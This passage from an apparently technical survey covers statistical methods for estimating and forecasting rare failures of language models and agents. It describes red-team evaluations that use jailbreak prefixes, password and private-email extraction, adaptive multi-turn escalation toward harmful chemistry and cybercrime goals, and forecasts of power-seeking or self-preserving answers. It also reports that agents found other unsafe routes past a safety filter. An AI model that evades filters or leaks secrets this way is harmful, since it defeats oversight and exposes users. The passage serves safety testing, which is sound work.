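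The prompts help to explain the high rates. They are short strings of characters from unrelated scripts, such as a musical symbol mixed with fragments of Hebrew, and contain no recognisable request. Many models correctly described such text as unreadable but then kept generating text. A Qwen model drafted a polite request for clarification, labelled it final, and went on revising it until it hit the limit. An OLMo model ended with an unbroken run of lion emoji. These are real faults, and someone could exploit them to waste a provider's money, but few ordinary users send such prompts.

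The choice of surrogate often changed the estimate by a large factor:

| Model and fault | Estimate with one surrogate | Estimate with another surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B, length | 54.5% (the model itself) | 0.93% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, length | 30.5% (the model itself) | 1.8% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Mistral-7B, length | 1.9% (the model itself) | 9.0% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Qwen3-14B, length | 0.33% (the model itself) | 0.39% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
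| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, repetition | 5.7% (Qwen3-0.6B) | 0.61% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, repetition | 5.0% (Qwen3-0.6B) | 0.088% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |

Each surrogate defines a different distribution of prompts, so both estimates in a row of the table can be correct. Eshra and colleagues recommend using the same surrogate for every model in a comparison. That makes the comparison fair, but the result can still depend on the choice of surrogate. In the last two rows, the two models' estimated repetition rates are about equal with one surrogate, but the Nemotron model's rate is seven times as high with the other.

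Prompt length also matters. For Qwen3-14B, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated rate of overlong answers fell from 1.0% with 20-token prompts to 0.086% with 80-token prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are controlled reference measures and don't estimate how common the faults are in deployment. They also checked splitting against random sampling in four cases. The average estimates from splitting fell within the 95% intervals from random sampling, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

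### Prompts built from templates

A template produces readable prompts with an exact distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used nine school maths problems with blanks for the names and numbers. One problem is to find the total length of the sucker fish attached to a fish, as a percentage of that fish's length. Each problem had about 100,000 versions, all equally likely under D. The model answered the same question up to 24 times, and it failed if the majority vote was wrong or tied.

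The failures were concentrated on a few values. In a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, came from versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong, and 81% of its failures on that problem involved the number 35.

This pattern suits the cross-entropy method. The program starts with uniform probabilities for each blank. It then runs a batch of prompts and raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures, repeating these two steps ten times. The final proposal mixes in at least 10% of the original distribution, so no weight can exceed 10. Every version of the problem still appears at least a tenth as often as in random testing, which protects against ignoring a whole group of failures.

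In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. For every other pairing of a model and a problem, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and there was almost none where failures were common and spread out. These figures count each vote as one run, even if it takes 16 answers. The reductions were largest when each vote used many answers, which cancels out random errors and leaves those the model makes consistently.

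On the fish problem, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All three models would score above 99.9% on an ordinary test, which would probably miss the difference this method reveals. The precise estimates mostly stop at around 1 in 10,000, short of "five nines", which means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Kim and colleagues report an upper bound of 5.3 in a million where a million draws produced no failure, but the draws reused stored answers to about 100,000 prompts, so they were not a million independent tests. The search would also have trouble getting started at lower failure rates, because a batch without any failures leaves the proposal unchanged, and at a rate of 1 in a million most batches of 100,000 prompts would contain none.

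Even within a single maths problem, the failure rate depends on D. If a school's worksheets used the fraction 2/7 twice as often as the template does, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on the juggling problem would rise by roughly 80%.

### Certificates for prompts drawn from a graph

A group at the University of Illinois uses random testing without any rare-event method, but lets the tester describe much richer distributions. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for this purpose. The tester supplies a graph, in which each node holds a piece of text and each edge links related nodes. A small medical graph might link the drug metoprolol to hypertension, which it treats, and to asthma, which can make it dangerous. The program then does the following:

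1. Draw a node at random, using weights that the tester has set.
2. Draw one or more of its neighbours in the same way.
3. Insert their text into a template to make a prompt, and run the model on it.
4. Have a judge mark the response.
5. Repeat with fresh draws, and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval from the number of failures.

The group calls this interval a certificate. It holds with a stated confidence and is not a proof about every prompt. It also assumes that the runs are independent and identically distributed, so Lumos requires a judge that keeps no memory of earlier runs and doesn't change during the test.

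One certificate covers Qwen-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, in simulated driving scenes. When the scene involved a right turn in the rain, the model gave incorrect and unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90%. Another certificate covers Qwen-3 (4B) on prompts designed to extract private email information. With 95% confidence, the model had at least a 24% chance of revealing some of that information. For the email test, Chaudhary and colleagues sampled prompts at random and used a program that gives guaranteed bounds on the model's behaviour for each prompt. The certificate therefore covers all the answers the model could give to each prompt, not just one sampled answer.

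The group had already used certificates to measure bias. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) compares a model's answers to requests that differ only in, for example, the group of people they mention. The test puts a random prefix before a fixed set of these requests and certifies how often the answers are biased. The prefix can be a string of random tokens, a mixture of known jailbreaks, or a jailbreak with small random changes to its embedding. The certificate applies to a randomly chosen prefix, not to the worst one, which an attacker would look for. Later work from the group extends certificates to multi-turn conversations.

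As with the chat service and the bilingual hospitals, the failure rate depends on the distribution, which here means the tester's weights. But these weights are written in the program, so a reader can see them and rerun the test with different ones.

### What each method needs and how low it reaches

| Method | Access to the model | Lowest failure rates | What the prompts represent |
|---|---|---|---|
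| Importance sampling on random tokens | Weights, to calculate gradients | About 1 in a billion, for one token from a tiny model | Strings of unrelated tokens |
| Splitting on activations | Weights | About 1 in a billion, for the same events | The same strings, through a fitted distribution of activations |
| RareTrap | Queries, plus the embeddings of a surrogate | About 1 in 4,300 | Unreadable text that depends on the surrogate |
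| Cross-entropy method on templates | Queries | About 1 in 10,000 | Versions of one maths problem, all equally likely |
| Graph certificates | Queries, plus a per-prompt verifier for the email test | An upper bound of about 3 divided by the number of clean tests | Whatever the graph, template and weights describe |

No method in the table needs the tested model's token probabilities to choose prompts. These probabilities matter for bounding q(x) for a fixed prompt, as in the email test.

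The methods that can estimate the lowest probabilities use the least realistic prompts and the simplest events. Graph certificates can cover realistic requests and complicated rules, but they need as many samples as any other random testing. Their intervals hold even if a search missed important failures. The template method gives similar protection if the sample is large enough, because it mixes in the original distribution. The other methods' intervals depend on a search having found all the important failures.

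An artificial distribution may be good enough for comparing two versions of a model, as long as their ranking stays the same when the distribution changes. To estimate how many users will receive a harmful answer, a developer needs a D that resembles those users' prompts. None of these studies estimates a rate below 1 in 10,000 for harmful answers to readable requests.

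## Can a small test forecast the worst failures of a large deployment?

Suppose 1 prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to give a harmful answer. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of containing such a prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses this example to argue for extrapolating from small tests. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting deliberately cause many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

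Extrapolation lets a tester forecast a rare failure without having to produce it. The tester scores ordinary test prompts by how close they come to causing the failure, looks for a pattern among the highest scores, and extends it to rarer prompts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. But many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and shallow measurements wouldn't reveal it.

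### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from q(x), the failure probability of a single prompt, which a tester can calculate from token probabilities or estimate by repeated sampling. A single answer only passes or fails, but q(x) also separates a prompt that fails once in a thousand answers from one that fails once in a billion. They convert each q into a score:

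s = −ln(−ln q).

The score rises with q, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, because q = exp(−exp(−s)).

The next step relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem is about the highest value in a large random sample. If the distribution of that value, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as the sample grows, the shape must belong to one of three families. Quantities with very heavy tails lead to the Fréchet family, many quantities with a hard upper limit lead to the Weibull family, and the normal distribution and many others lead to the Gumbel family.

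Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel family. Let S(s) be the fraction of prompts that score above s. At high scores, its logarithm should then be close to a straight line:

ln S(s) ≈ a × s + b, with a below zero.

The score that one prompt in n exceeds has S(s) = 1/n, so

s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore adds the same amount to the score. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model's scores behave this way. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with training, where more computing lowers a model's loss along a similar curve, but the main support for the assumption is how accurate the forecasts are.

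To make a forecast, the tester follows four steps:

1. Measure q(x) for m test prompts and convert the results to scores.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and treat the i-th highest as the score that a fraction i/(m + 1) of prompts exceed.
3. Fit a and b by least squares to these ten points.
4. Put the size of the deployment, n, into the formula for s(n), and convert the score back to a probability.

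Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts. The ten highest scores lie close to a line on which 1 prompt in 100 has a q of at least 0.001 and 1 in 1,000 has a q of at least 0.01. That line has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58.

| Rarity of the prompt | −ln q | Score | q | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.010 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 | Forecast |
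| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.129 | Forecast |

The forecast is that the worst prompt in a deployment of 100,000 will fail about 13% of the time. The ten points span only a factor of ten in rarity, and the forecast extends the line by another factor of 100, so small errors in the slope can change the result substantially. The forecast would be 4% if the value at 1 in 1,000 were 0.005 instead of 0.01, and 29% if it were 0.02.

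### Three kinds of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities.

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest q among the n deployment prompts. In the example it is 13%.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the fraction of prompts whose q exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 10%, the line in the example gives about 1 prompt in 51,000.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once, or 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_n).

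Aggregate risk can be high even if no prompt is very dangerous. In the example, the line implies that the riskiest 1% of prompts fail about 0.5% of the time on average. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about 1,000 of these, which would cause about five failures, so the aggregate risk is about 99% even before counting the other 99,000 prompts. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing values of q at random, using the test results for common prompts and the line for rarer ones.

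### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each prompt, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model under test would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, and compared the results with those of a simpler method, which they call the log-normal method, that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

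The forecast from the ten highest scores was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten and 2 means a factor of 100.

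| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 prompts | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

If 72% of the worst-query forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was below 0.02. Forecasting one in a trillion when the truth is one in a billion is a thousandfold error, but it may not change any decision.

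For behaviour frequency, the log-normal method became less accurate as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, while the line became slightly more accurate. The log-normal method is fitted mostly to ordinary prompts, and a slight misfit there can become a huge error far out in the tail.

Counting only one exact sentence as harmful misses the other ways a model can give the same information, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted an answer as a failure if it contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. A tester who assumed that the deployment would be no worse than the test would have been off by a factor of about 3. In 75% of the cases where no test prompt had a q above 0.5 but some deployment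 prompt did, the method predicted that one would.

They also forecast whether some standing instruction from an operator would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Over 100,000 instructions, with various jobs and personalities, their method's average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When they combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

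A tester can use the same forecasts to plan a red-teaming budget. In 223 comparisons, a tester could buy many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecast was right about which option was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

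All these tests assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and hope that past traffic or a small trial release can supply representative prompts. Their simulated attackers also don't adapt. Each prompt is an independent draw, whereas a real attacker can read the model's refusals and try something else.

In the worst-query experiment, the simulated deployments were at most 900 times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect that a forecast for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked a forecast for a deployment that much larger than its test.

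A fitted tail can also describe the data without supporting a forecast. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fits slopes to the severity of errors in open-weight language models, but warns that the slopes summarise the shape of the distribution and are not calibrated for extrapolation. It instead estimates errors per million queries from direct counts, which can miss rare errors. In about 4,000 answers from Mistral-Small-24B, the judge found three errors at severity 3.5 or above and none at 4.0 or above. The estimate for the higher level is therefore zero per million, but finding no errors in a sample of that size only supports a 95% upper bound of about 750 per million.

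### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the error in the worst-query forecast splits into three main parts, plus a remainder that is small for some tails but not all.

*Ranking noise* arises because the tester doesn't know how rare each test prompt is. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but there is about an 18% chance that the prompt is rarer than 1 in 5,000 and about a 14% chance that it is more common than 1 in 500. This noise is the same for every model except for its scale, which depends on how quickly the model's scores rise with rarity. With ten scores, it makes the forecast too high on average. If the tail is exactly straight and the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast equals the worst score expected from a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. This may be why most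 of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too high. Choosing the assumed rarities better can remove the average error, but not the scatter.

*Curvature* in the true tail causes errors in a straight-line forecast. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly with rarity than the line does, and too low if they rise faster.

*Missing kinds of prompt* make the forecast too low. Suppose that a rare kind of prompt, such as a particular jailbreak, makes up a fraction ε of the distribution and scores far higher than everything else. The probability that a test of m prompts contains none of them while a deployment of n prompts contains at least one is

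(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the chance of this outcome is about 90% for a test of 1,000 prompts and a deployment of 100,000. Both sets come from the same distribution, so the forecast can fail badly even when Jones and colleagues' stated assumption holds.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on 85,601 user prompts to ChatGPT that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. A reply counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They tried eleven models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true worst probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

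These figures describe a small test and the least favourable deployment size for each model. A related experiment used the smallest Qwen3 model and deployments ten times as large as the tests. The average forecast for a similar score was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Forecasts of other quantities, such as the length of an answer, were mostly too high. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that those scores approach a ceiling while the line keeps rising. Because forecasts can be too low or too high, a developer can't correct them with one fixed safety margin.

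### Why a better forecasting method can't find a missing kind

The model discussed earlier fails only on bilingual questions about medicine doses, which are one in a million inputs to the general chat service. A second model handles these questions safely and responds identically to every other prompt. A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain no such question, in which case both models will get the same scores. Any method that uses only those scores must then make the same forecast for both. But a deployment of a billion prompts would contain about 1,000 of these questions, and only the first model would fail on them.

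A more flexible curve can follow a bend in the tail, but it is still fitted without data on the missing prompts. A developer can also calibrate the forecasts by comparing past forecasts with what happened and correcting the average error. If missing prompts usually make the forecast ten times too low, calibration can correct for that, but it can't identify which model has an unusually large error. A forecast could do better only if a model's scores on common prompts helped predict its scores on the rare ones.

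The test therefore has to contain the kinds of input that cause the worst failures, and one example of each may not be enough. If a kind makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, a randomly sampled test needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. With only one or two examples, the forecast is unstable because each extra high score can change the line's slope. The test needs well over 100,000 prompts for all ten of the highest scores to come from the rare kind. A developer who already knows about the rare kind can write such prompts and forecast their tail separately, but this doesn't help with kinds that nobody has thought of.

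Angell and colleagues tested the easier case by using the estimated q of 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst q among the other 70%, which served as the deployment set. If F(t) is the fraction of prompts with a q of at most t, the probability that at least one of n new prompts has a q above t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. The forecasts matched the results closely. But each original request had 25 versions, and they split the versions at random, so almost every request appeared in both sets. The deployment set therefore had new wordings but hardly any new requests, and it was only about twice as large as the test set.

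### Training the model to match the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. The shape of the tail depends on the model's weights, so training can make it easier to predict:

1. Take a large set of prompts, and split it at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment.
2. Use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the simulated deployment.
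3. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the actual scores.
4. Repeat with new random splits and other sets of prompts.

A model could also become predictable by failing more often. In one early version of the training, the average squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version therefore blocks any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a prompt's score. It also penalizes changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

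The main language-model experiment is a game in which the model's instructions contain a secret password and the prompts are attempts to extract it. Most prompts are moderately hard attacks, but about 0.3% end in text that an optimisation program chose to make the model reveal the password. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. On passwords not used in training, the training reduced the squared forecast error of a small Qwen3 model by a factor of about 60. The forecast probabilities were typically off by a factor of about 57 before training and less than 2 afterwards. Calibrating the original forecasts and training the model directly to keep the password secret each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

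The training also lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as direct safety training did. At probabilities that low, it hardly matters whether a forecast is off by a factor of two or a million. A gentler version, which keeps the scores near their original values, is a more useful test of forecasting. It reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic ChatGPT prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. It also made the model safer, lowering the highest probability of an offensive first word by a factor of about 50.

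Training can lower a model's score without preserving its useful behaviour. In the first training runs on the toxic prompts, the models' replies to ordinary questions collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. The penalty that should have prevented this applied to the start of the model's reasoning instead of the start of its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for the method. After they moved the penalty to the start of the reply in the gentler version, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

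A model might also learn not to begin its answer with the password but still reveal it later. To check this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer answers from each version of a larger Qwen3 model. The original revealed the password in 388 of its answers, and the trained model in none. Direct safety training also reduced the number to zero.

The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and the scores for language models covered only the first token of a reply. The method also needs deployment-sized sets of prompts for training, so it saves effort mainly when a developer needs many later forecasts from small tests. They evaluated the trained models on new passwords and prompts, but only of the kinds included in training. If a dangerous kind of prompt is missing from both the training sets and the test, training cannot directly lower the score for that kind of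 prompt, and the forecast can still be far too low.

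## Do the methods carry over to agents that act over many steps?

Statistical model checking carries over to agents almost unchanged if the tester treats a whole run as one test. The tester draws a task, lets the agent work until it finishes or reaches a step limit, and has the judge mark the run as a pass or a failure. If 299 independent runs all pass, the failure probability per run is below 1% with 95% confidence, however many actions each run takes. The method requires independence between runs but not between the steps within a run.

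The probability of a run has more parts than the probability of a single answer. Let aₜ be the agent's action at step t, oₜ what the environment returns (such as a web page or an error message), and hₜ everything that happened before that step. Then

P(run) = D(task) × the product over all steps of π(aₜ | hₜ) × E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ),

where π is the agent's distribution of actions and E is the environment's distribution of replies. The test distribution therefore includes E as well as the choice of task. A tester with access to token probabilities can calculate π, but nobody has a formula for E on the open internet.

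Importance sampling doesn't always need a model of the environment. If the tester replaces the agent with an unsafe variant and leaves the environment unchanged, the probability of the environment's responses, E, appears in both the numerator and denominator of the importance weight and cancels out. But a few runs can easily dominate the estimate, as in other long simulations.

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested how the environment affects agents on 20 tasks, such as booking flights. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, agents succeeded 96.9% of the time on the original tasks and 88.1% after Gupta reworded the tasks and added distracting details. Gupta also made the tools time out or return partial data. Success then fell by 7.5% for a simple agent and by 10% for one that reflects on its mistakes. The study used few tasks and measured failures to finish them rather than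 safety failures, but its results show that a single failure rate can't describe an agent in every environment.

### A rule about the order of events

Many safety rules for agents concern the order of actions. One example is "never send a file outside the company before approval". In temporal logic, the rule for a file f is

¬send(f) W approve(f).

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W ("weak until") means that the left side must hold at every step until the right side becomes true, or for the whole run if it never does. To check a run, a program only has to track whether each file is waiting for approval, approved, or sent in breach of the rule.

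| Step | What happens | Contract | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent emails both files to a colleague in the company | Waiting | Waiting |
| 2 | A manager approves the contract | Approved | Waiting |
| 3 | The agent emails the contract to a supplier | Approved | Waiting |
| 4 | The agent emails the price list to the supplier | Approved | Broken |
| 5 | The manager approves the price list | Approved | Broken |

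The run breaks the rule at step 4, and the approval at step 5 doesn't undo the violation. If steps 4 and 5 were swapped, the same five events would follow the rule. A judge that looks at each action separately can't tell the two runs apart.

The formula is simple, but the tester also has to define "send" and "approve" in terms of tool calls. An agent can send a file by attaching it to an email, pasting its text into a web form or creating a public link. If the checker recognises only attachments, it will pass runs that break the rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of safety rules for agents and concludes that writing the specification is the bottleneck. When language models translated plain English into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

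An agent that never sends anything also satisfies the rule, so a tester who measures only violations may prefer a useless agent. Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the share of tasks an agent completes both correctly and safely. In one study they describe, a safety filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Their review rates the evidence for most of its main claims as very weak.

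The file rule also gives a search little guidance. Temporal-logic robustness works well for distances between aircraft, but there is no natural distance between an approved file and an unapproved one. A tester could build a severity score from stages, such as opening a confidential file, drafting an email to an outsider and attaching the file. Multilevel splitting could use these stages as its levels, though it might miss leaks that take another route.

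### Small risks over many steps

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 200 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.0%.

Steps in a real run are rarely independent, because each action depends on what the agent has already read and done. This can make the true figure much lower or much higher:

| How failures occur | Chance of at least one failure in 200 steps |
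|---|---|
| Every step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance | 2.0% |
| One run in 1,000 goes wrong from the start and fails at 1 step in 10, and the other runs never fail | 0.1% |
| The chance starts at 1 in 10,000, but at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent wrongly concludes it has approval, after which it fails at 1 step in 20 | 18% |

In the second row, the average failure rate per step is still 1 in 10,000, but the failures are concentrated in a few runs. In the third row, a tester who checks only first steps would measure 1 in 10,000, while the average over whole runs is about 1 in 210.

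*TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in long conversations, gives two bounds that don't require independence. The first is that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each step, each averaged over the histories that the model actually reaches. For the first two rows the sum is 2%, so dependence alone can't raise the risk above 2% if the average rate per step is right. For the third row the sum is about 95%, which is a valid limit but far above the true 18%. The second is a lower bound. If the chance of failure at each step is at least c when no failure has happened yet, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is at least 1 − (1 − c)^T.

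Testing single steps also saves little work compared with testing whole runs. A tester who adds up per-step failure rates to show that fewer than 1% of 200-step runs fail must show that the rate per step is below 1 in 20,000. This takes about 59,900 clean single-step tests, each starting from a realistic history. Showing the same thing by testing whole runs takes 299 clean runs, or 59,800 steps.

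An attacker may steer a conversation towards the states where the model is weakest. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by using the worst case. Let c now be the lowest probability of staying safe for one more turn, over all safe states of the conversation and all messages the attacker may send. The probability of staying safe for k turns is then at least c^k, however the turns depend on each other. If c is 0.95, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is about 60% for 10 turns, but only about 8% for 50. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because the probability is exactly c^k when the turns are independent and each is safe with probability c.

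The paper then adds assumptions to tighten the bound. If conversations mostly stay within clusters of similar states, and moves between clusters are the main danger, the tester can bound turns within a cluster separately from turns that move between clusters. In an example with 20 turns and three moves, this raises the guaranteed chance of staying safe from 12% to 24%. A second proposal replaces c with β, the lowest probability that a turn keeps the conversation safe and also preserves most of its distance from the unsafe region. Any turn that meets this condition also keeps the conversation safe, so β can't be greater than the true c. The paper presents β^k as an improvement when β is greater than c, which can happen only if the tester's figure for c is too low.

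The certificate covers attackers who make small edits to a reference message, up to five characters in the main experiments. Tests on six models also included attacks that lead the model towards harm over several turns, which the certificate doesn't cover. The observed share of safe conversations was still 19 to 30 percentage points above the certified bound.

Testers can also model the dependence directly. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a Markov chain to describe how models change their answers to maths questions during a conversation. The predicted accuracy at the tenth turn was off by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Answers change often enough for testers to estimate the transition probabilities from modest samples, but a chain for rare safety failures would require estimates for transitions they have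 hardly ever seen.

### Certifying whole conversations

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of dependent turns by treating a whole conversation as one draw. This lets them extend certificates from single prompts to sequences of questions. They started from 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime. For each goal, they collected 100 questions that were written by language models and less harmful than the goal, then linked questions that were similar in meaning but not nearly identical.

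They then drew conversations from this graph in several ways. One method picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak in front of some of them. Another adapts to the model's replies, so the next question tends to be closer to the harmful goal after an answer and further away after a refusal. The conversations are still independent draws, because the rule for adapting is the same in each. A conversation counts as a failure if the judge, GPT-4o, decides that any answer reveals what the goal asks for.

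For each goal and method, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations and calculated a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. The table gives the medians of the interval limits across the 40 cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random questions with some jailbreaks | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% to 94% | 54% to 81% |
| Mistral-Large | 65% to 89% | 57% to 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% to 31% | 32% to 61% |
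| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% to 21% | 20% to 47% |
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7% | 0% to 7% |

Random questions with jailbreaks produced more failures in DeepSeek-R1, while adaptive questions produced more in Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b. A certificate for one way of sampling conversations is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves under another. Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model fails often, but not that it fails rarely, because the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.1% even if none of the 50 contains a failure.

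The experiments also show why testers can't calculate a conversation's failure rate by multiplying the rates for single questions. DeepSeek-R1, Mistral-Large and gpt-oss-120b each refused a dangerous question asked on its own, but answered it when it came later in a conversation. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower limit on the failure rate in conversations was more than five percentage points above the rate for single questions in 157 of 160 cases. Some of this gap would appear even if the turns were independent, because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail.

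### Model checking with a language model inside

Published applications of model checking to systems that contain language models are still small. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) tested a simulation of segregation in a city. About 320 simulated residents live on a grid, and each moves if too few neighbours belong to its own group. Ordinary residents count similar neighbours with a fixed rule. One resident instead passes short descriptions of its neighbours to a language model, which calls one tool for each similar neighbour and another for each different one.

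The researchers first checked four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, on this counting task. The two smallest sometimes called the wrong tool or got stuck, while the two largest passed every check. A statistical model checker then ran the whole simulation repeatedly and estimated the share of satisfied residents at each of 60 steps. It stopped when every 95% interval was at most 0.1 wide.

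Twenty runs were enough with and without the language model, and the two versions gave indistinguishable results. The ordinary simulation took about 2 seconds in total. The version with the language model took 8,917 seconds, because each run called the model 61 times at about 7.3 seconds per call. At that speed, the 2,995 failure-free runs needed to bound a failure rate at 1 in 1,000 would take about 15 days on the same machine.

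Blando and colleagues sampled complete runs and modelled the city. Their guarantee covers the precision of an average and doesn't show that the agent is safe. One resident out of 320 can directly change the share of satisfied residents by only about 0.003, so with an interval 0.1 wide, an agent that was always wrong could easily go unnoticed. To test the agent itself, they would need a rule about its own actions.

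*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) calculates probabilities instead of sampling. PCTL is a temporal logic that can express the probability of an event. The program builds a Markov chain in which each state is an unfinished text. At each step it follows the most likely next tokens until they cover a chosen share of the probability, such as 80%, or reach a maximum number, such as 15. It assigns the remaining probability to a single end state. An ordinary model checker then calculates the exact probability of the event in this chain.

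For the opening "The player won because", the program calculated a 3.65% chance that Mistral-7B would write something associated with men within five tokens. The calculation used 255,085 states and took about 13 hours. The 3.65% is exact for the reduced chain but only a lower bound for the real model, because the end state may contain more such texts. If the chain keeps 80% of the probability at each of five steps, it can leave out up to 67% of the total probability.

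The outputs in these experiments were two to ten tokens long, while an agent's run may contain many thousands. The method also needs token probabilities and, for a whole run, the probability of everything the environment might return. It could check a very short decision, such as whether an agent chooses "approve" or "reject", but not a whole run.

### Bounding the risk of a tool call

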